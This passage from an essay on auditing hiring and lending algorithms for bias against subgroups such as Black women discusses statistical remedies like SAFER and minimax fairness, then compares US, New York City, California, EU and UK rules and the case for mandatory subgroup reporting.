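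A tester who presumed the software unfair would first choose the largest tolerable gap, say five points, and then require the whole interval to fall within that limit. This test had too few volunteers to meet that standard. Even if the software had found the same share of Black women and Black men, the interval would have extended about seven points in each direction. The laboratory would have needed roughly twice as many volunteers to narrow it to five.

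"Unresolved" is a more accurate description of the result. The next step should depend on the stakes and on who could collect more data. The developer or user of a system can usually recruit more volunteers or keep better records, while the people in a small subgroup cannot, so it seems fair to put the burden of proof on the developer when mistakes are serious.

### Levelling down

The 32% lender could score perfectly on every parity measure in this section by approving only 32% of every subgroup. It would make 320 loans instead of 482, and non-white women would gain nothing. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Kearns and colleagues rely on the same possibility to guarantee that their training problem always has a solution, since a classifier that approves everyone or refuses everyone treats all subgroups equally.

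Unlike levelling down, redistribution benefits some people at the expense of others. If the lender had money for only 482 loans, it could bring every subgroup to 48.2% by moving about 16 loans from other applicants to non-white women. Levelling down is most wasteful where nothing is scarce. For example, a hospital can make its diagnoses more accurate for Black women without making them less accurate for anyone else.

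Developers can level down without intending to, because a penalty for unequal results shrinks whether the model gets better for one group or worse for another. Small samples make this more likely, since the model may lose accuracy to remove gaps due only to chance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* calls this fairness overfitting and proposes a training method, SAFER, that mainly penalizes gaps too large for chance to explain.

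A German credit dataset contained almost no statistically significant gaps between subgroups in true positive rates. On this dataset, SAFER kept the model's log loss, a measure of how far its predicted probabilities are from the outcomes, at about 0.53. Without the significance threshold, strong fairness penalties raised it to about 0.69, the score of a model that gives every applicant a 50% chance. On five datasets, SAFER had the lowest log loss of the methods that cut significant excess by at least half, though its lead over the closest alternative was negligible on the German data. But SAFER also does little about real gaps in subgroups too small to produce significant results.

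Another remedy is to define fairness as a minimum standard that every subgroup must meet, as Himmelreich and colleagues do. Making predictions less accurate for one group can then never improve a system's score. However, a system with 99% accuracy for one subgroup and 86% for another would meet an 85% standard, and many people would still object to the gap. The standard also works best for accuracy, which is good for everyone, whereas a higher approval rate is not always an improvement.

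A developer can instead train a model to minimize the error rate of its worst-off subgroup, which is called minimax fairness. Raising the error rates of better-off subgroups neither improves nor worsens the result, as long as those rates stay below the worst one. The developer therefore needs a further rule, such as choosing the most accurate model overall among those that do equally well for the worst-off subgroup. Prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipients are, avoids this problem because it gives some weight to everyone, but someone has to decide how much more a benefit to the worst-off should count.

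Comparing each subgroup's results before and after a correction will expose the simplest cases, in which no subgroup benefits, whichever measure a developer uses. If the 32% lender cut every approval rate to 32%, the comparison would show 162 fewer loans overall and no subgroup with more.

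## Which groups legally required audits compare

A lender or an employer that tests race and sex separately may be doing everything the law requires. Few laws require a statistical fairness test, and of those in the table, only New York City's hiring law requires one for combinations such as Black women. The rules also differ in what they measure, whose data they use and what follows from a good result.

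| Rule | Groups compared | Measure | Data | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Uniform Guidelines (1978) | Each sex; each race or ethnic group | Impact ratio, usually against 0.8 | The employer's own applicants, job by job | Usually no need to prove that the selection process is valid |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Each sex, each race or ethnic group, and every combination of the two | Impact ratio | Past decisions, sometimes from several employers, or test data | There is no pass mark |
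| California's rules on automated hiring | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Testing can help the employer's defence in court |
| EU AI Act | Not specified | Not specified | The data used to train, validate and test the system | The developer has met one of several conditions for selling the system |
| EU Pay Transparency Directive | Women and men doing equal work | Gap in average pay, against 5% | The employer's payroll | No joint review of pay with workers' representatives |

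### The Uniform Guidelines

The Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, forbid unjustified adverse impact on any race, sex or ethnic group. That wording leaves unclear whether Black women count as a group. Five federal agencies settled the matter in 1979 with official answers, published as the EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation*. According to the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, which reproduces the answers, employers have no obligation to compare white men, white women, Black men and Black women. The agencies reasoned that neutral and objective procedures with no adverse impact on any race or sex "are unlikely to have an impact against a subgroup".

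The agencies offered no evidence for this prediction, and it doesn't follow arithmetically. The lender that approved 32% of non-white women and 50% of everyone else would pass the separate tests for race and sex. The prediction may have been more reasonable for the written exams of the 1970s than for a model that learns its own combinations of clues.

Employers must keep records, and the apparent exclusion of a subgroup may suggest discrimination. An employer that had hired no Black women therefore could not rely entirely on good hiring figures for women and for Black people. But employers don't have to check whether they are excluding a subgroup, and rejected applicants rarely have the figures.

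This omission matters because an employer that finds no adverse impact in the ratios for a job's whole selection process usually doesn't have to examine the separate stages or show that they predict good work. An employer that does find adverse impact must provide that evidence, change the process or justify it in some other way. A test that harms only Black women may never trigger this requirement. The EEOC does warn that a pass is not a licence for "up to 20% discrimination", since other evidence can still prove a violation.

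The guidelines also generally require employers to run a test for a group only if it makes up at least 2% of the local labour force or of the relevant applicants or workforce. If Black people were 3% of each, and half of them were women, the employer would have to run a test for Black people as a group, but a 2% minimum for subgroups would exclude Black women, who would be 1.5%.

When a low ratio rests on small numbers, the agencies want more information, such as figures for a longer period, before acting. They still preferred the four-fifths rule to significance tests for most purposes, because significance tests on small samples often miss even a large real difference. The same reasoning would support calculating a ratio for Black women and treating a low one as a reason to collect more evidence.

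### Federal enforcement since April 2025

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as the law allowed (Executive Order 14281). Under this legal theory, which is the basis for adverse-impact tests, an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a group, even unintentionally. The order, as quoted by the Justice Department, objected that unequal outcomes had come to create a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination. The Justice Department and the EEOC then dropped the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

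The Justice Department went further in June 2026. Its Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they press employers to make decisions by race. It accepts disparate impact only as a way to uncover practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. On this reading, a worker must prove that a particular practice caused the disparity and identify an alternative that would serve the employer equally well with less disparate impact. The employer needs only a reasonable business purpose, and background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise.

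Federal agencies have been withdrawing the guidelines. OPM, the government's personnel office, removed references to them from its hiring regulations in July. The Labor Department repealed its rules for federal contractors, including its copy of the guidelines, effective 26 October, according to HR Daily Advisor. By October the EEOC had sent its repeal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists November 2026 for the final rule and January 2027 for its effective date. If the EEOC keeps to that timetable, its copy still applies in December 2026 but will stop applying in January.

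These steps do not repeal Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. Congress wrote disparate impact into it in 1991, as the Democratic congressman Bobby Scott noted in a letter objecting to the policy change (Scott, 2026). Workers and state agencies can still bring disparate impact claims. The Justice Department's opinion guides the executive branch but does not bind the courts. The guidelines never had the force of a statute either, because Title VII lets the EEOC make binding rules only on procedure, records and reporting, as the agency acknowledges.

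A worker who suspects that a hiring program disadvantages Black women can no longer expect a federal agency to take up a disparate impact claim, and needs a lawyer and the employer's data to bring one herself. Employers also have less reason to produce useful figures openly. National Law Review advises them to keep analysing their data because they can still be sued, but to do it through lawyers so that the results may stay confidential.

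The federal government is also giving up a source of data on subgroups. For six decades, larger private employers have reported the makeup of their workforce to the EEOC on a form called the EEO-1, which now applies to those with at least 100 employees. The form lists the number of women and men of each race in each broad job category, so it can show that a company employs no Black women as managers. It can't show selection rates because it doesn't include applicants.

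In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending these reports and scheduled a public hearing for August. Hsu (2026) reports that the commission voted 2–1 in December to overturn the 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions to have had it independently audited for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The law takes its categories from the federal EEO-1 form, which has two sexes and seven racial and ethnic groups. Auditors must calculate results for each of these nine categories. Unlike the Uniform Guidelines, the law also requires results for the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Hispanic men and Black women.

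The law refers to the categories that federal rules require employers to report on the federal form, and those rules are ending. The city may need to list those categories in its own law to avoid an argument about what an audit must cover.

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the ordinary impact ratio. For a tool that only scores them, the auditor calculates the share of each category that scores above the median for the whole sample, then divides each share by the highest one. This method can miss a large gap among the top scores. Suppose a tool scores 100 white men and 100 Black women, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews the top 20, and they are 17 white men and 3 Black women, the ratio for Black women at the interview stage is 0.18.

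An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must explain the exclusion and give the category's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio. Like size weighting, the cutoff depends on a category's share of the data, which is a poor indicator of reliability. In an audit of 100,000 people, the auditor could omit the ratio for a category with 1,900 members.

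The city's rules allow an audit to pool past decisions from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on such an audit only if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If there are too few past decisions for a meaningful test, the auditor may use test data instead. Pooling gives small subgroups more members, but it can hide adverse impact in particular jobs, as it did in data from the hiring vendor pymetrics.

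When Bommasani and colleagues grouped the pymetrics positions by occupation, the combined ratio for Black applicants in architecture and engineering was 0.65, though only eight positions had enough data. The vendor tried to remove bias from each model before using it, and outside researchers had confirmed this for seven models in a study the vendor funded. Such checks can't replace counting what happened to real applicants.

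Missing records are another weakness. New York's rules require a summary to include the number of people with no recorded sex or race, but the calculations exclude them. In the pymetrics data, 52% of applicants had no recorded sex, and even more had no recorded race. A table of 14 ratios could therefore cover only a minority of the people the tool assessed.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 for Black women and legally keep using the tool under that law, though the figure might help someone suing under another. "Passed a New York bias audit" therefore means only that an auditor did the calculations. Disclosure could still work if employers publish the results and applicants, journalists and regulators read them.

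Few employers published audits at first. In a study published in 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 required notices. The researchers called this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking the law or has decided that the law doesn't apply. The city's definition gives employers much discretion. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose managers also read the résumés may therefore conclude that it doesn't have to publish an audit.

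The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right office. Complaints would also be rare when most candidates don't know how a tool assessed them, so the small number is weak evidence that employers were obeying the law.

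### California

California has stronger rules on liability but does not require a bias audit. Regulations in force since October 2025 clarify that the state's employment discrimination law covers automated decision systems, and require employers to keep related records for four years. If a worker sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, what they covered, and how the employer responded to the results.

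Since January 2025, California's civil rights laws have also expressly protected people against discrimination on a combination of characteristics, so plaintiffs there don't need the argument in *Jefferies* about what "or" means. With both changes in place, if an employer had tested its program on race and on sex separately, a Black woman could argue that the tests did not cover the discrimination she alleges. The regulations don't say that an employer must test every combination, so a court would have to decide how much testing was enough.

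The rules may soon become more specific. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (July 2026) described bills that would add testing and transparency duties for employers and the developers of these tools.

California's approach avoids New York's main problem, since an employer can't escape liability by deciding that its tool played a minor part. But it works mostly after the harm, because someone has to suspect discrimination and sue before a court asks what the employer tested. Applicants could, in principle, learn about a problem in advance from a published audit.

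### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act regulates systems it classes as high-risk, including those for hiring and for assessing people's credit. Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. The article doesn't specify which metric to use, how much disparity is acceptable or which groups to compare. A developer could compare every combination of race and sex, or compare only women with men and argue that this was appropriate.

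The developer of a high-risk system must give customers instructions that describe, where appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups. An employer could use this provision to ask for results for Black women. But developers of most hiring and credit systems check their own compliance, so no outside auditor has to agree with their choice of groups.

EU privacy law also makes it harder for European developers to get the data. It gives special protection to information about ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Testing by sex is therefore legally easier than testing by ethnicity, or by both together. Article 10, as adopted in 2024, allows developers to use protected information to detect and correct bias only when strictly necessary. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be adequate.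 They must also restrict access to the protected information, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. This permission makes subgroup tests possible, but a cautious developer might still prefer not to hold the data.

An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring and credit software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Older accounts give August 2026 as the start date. Because of the delay, evidence on how developers choose which groups to compare will take years to appear.

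EU discrimination law gives little help in choosing which groups to compare, because it mostly treats each protected attribute separately, as Wolters observes in *Beyond Silos*. He counts 17 protected attributes in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which produce about 131,000 combinations, though he thinks more than three or four attributes will rarely matter in one case. The 17 attributes form only 136 pairs, so the total number of combinations overstates the difficulty.

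The EU's 2023 Pay Transparency Directive recognises discrimination based on sex combined with another protected ground, but does not require employers to collect data on any ground except sex. A court can therefore find that an employer underpaid Black women because they were Black women, even though the employer's mandatory reports contain only averages for women and men.

Comparing women's average pay with men's can hide the underpayment of non-white women. An employer must review pay jointly with workers' representatives if the gap between women and men doing equal work is at least 5% and the employer neither justifies it on objective grounds nor corrects it within six months. Suppose a company pays non-white women €40,000 and everyone else in the same role €50,000. If non-white women are a fifth of the women, women earn €48,000 on average, 4% less than men, so the company doesn't have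 to carry out the joint review.

Britain has had a clause on combined discrimination since 2010, but no government has brought it into force. Section 14 of the Equality Act would let someone bring a claim if an employer treated them worse because of a combination of two characteristics, such as race and sex. The claimant would be compared with a person who shared neither characteristic, and would not have to prove discrimination on each ground separately. The clause covers only direct discrimination, which means worse treatment because of the characteristics themselves. Even if it came into force, it would not make a statistical gap unlawful or require an employer to calculate a rate for Black women.

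### The case for mandatory subgroup reporting

The best argument for requiring subgroup figures is that nobody can calculate them from separate figures for race and sex, and only the employer or its vendor has the records. A rejected applicant knows only her own result. Separate averages can also direct attention to the wrong people, as they did with the British police's face search.

In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, makes a related case for keeping disparate-impact law. Burrows argues that the law's test, whether a screening tool measures what the job requires, is well suited to a program whose decisions even the employer may be unable to explain. Subgroup figures would help show when to apply that test, but a low selection rate doesn't show whether the tool measures the right thing.

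Cost is a weak objection to the subgroup calculation itself. Once an employer has recorded each applicant's race and sex, a computer can count Black women almost instantly. Most of the expense comes from collecting the records, paying an auditor and dealing with the results, and much of it would also arise from testing race and sex separately. The EEOC has estimated that its demographic reports take employers 5.2 million hours and about $273 million a year, a serious burden, but the EEO-1 already breaks down each race by sex.

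Privacy is a better objection. Applicants may not want to tell an employer their race, let alone their religion or sexual orientation, and a leak could expose them to the discrimination the data were meant to detect. Results for small groups can also reveal individual outcomes. If a published audit lists three Native American women and a selection rate of zero, anyone who knows that one of them applied can tell that the tool rejected her. New York makes this more likely by requiring summaries to show the count and rate for an excluded category. A law could instead require employers to send the full table to a regulator and let them publish only the larger categories. That would protect applicants, but the public would have to rely on the regulator to review the smaller categories.

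Having few applicants in a subgroup doesn't justify leaving it out, but it makes a fixed pass mark unreliable. Suppose a tool treats all 14 of New York's combined categories identically and selects half of the applicants. The lowest impact ratio will typically be about 0.6 by chance alone with 50 people in each category, and about 0.9 with 1,000 in each. A law that penalized every ratio below 0.8 would therefore penalize many small employers for using fair tools. Reports should include the counts and a margin of error, and an employer with few applicants could combine several years of results for the same job. This is better than combining results from different employers, because the figures still describe the job people applied for.

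The Office of Legal Counsel raises the most fundamental objection, that comparing outcomes pushes employers to select by race. It points out that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another. An employer that fears a lawsuit may therefore find it safest to select each group at similar rates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated, because it lacked a strong basis for believing that using the results would have made it liable. Reporting on subgroups could strengthen this pressure, because comparing 14 categories creates more chances of a bad ratio than comparing two sexes or seven races.

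If a program rejects Black women because it marks down gaps in employment, and those gaps don't predict poor work, the employer can also respond by no longer counting them against anyone. The opinion would treat even this neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose were to alter the racial balance. Yet it also says that refusing an equally good alternative with less disparate impact can be evidence of discrimination, and an employer can hardly know that it is refusing one unless it compares outcomes. The opinion also accepts statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, and the easiest way to detect an employer that deliberately rejected only Black women would be to count Black women as a separate group.

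The objection is therefore much stronger against automatic liability than against measurement. A law could require the figures, set no quota or pass mark, forbid employers to use race or sex in individual decisions, and treat a large, reliable gap as a reason to examine what the tool measures. A company that has to publish an embarrassing ratio might still quietly adjust its scores by group, but how often that would happen is unknown. New York's law could have provided evidence, but too few employers have published audits to show how they respond to the results.
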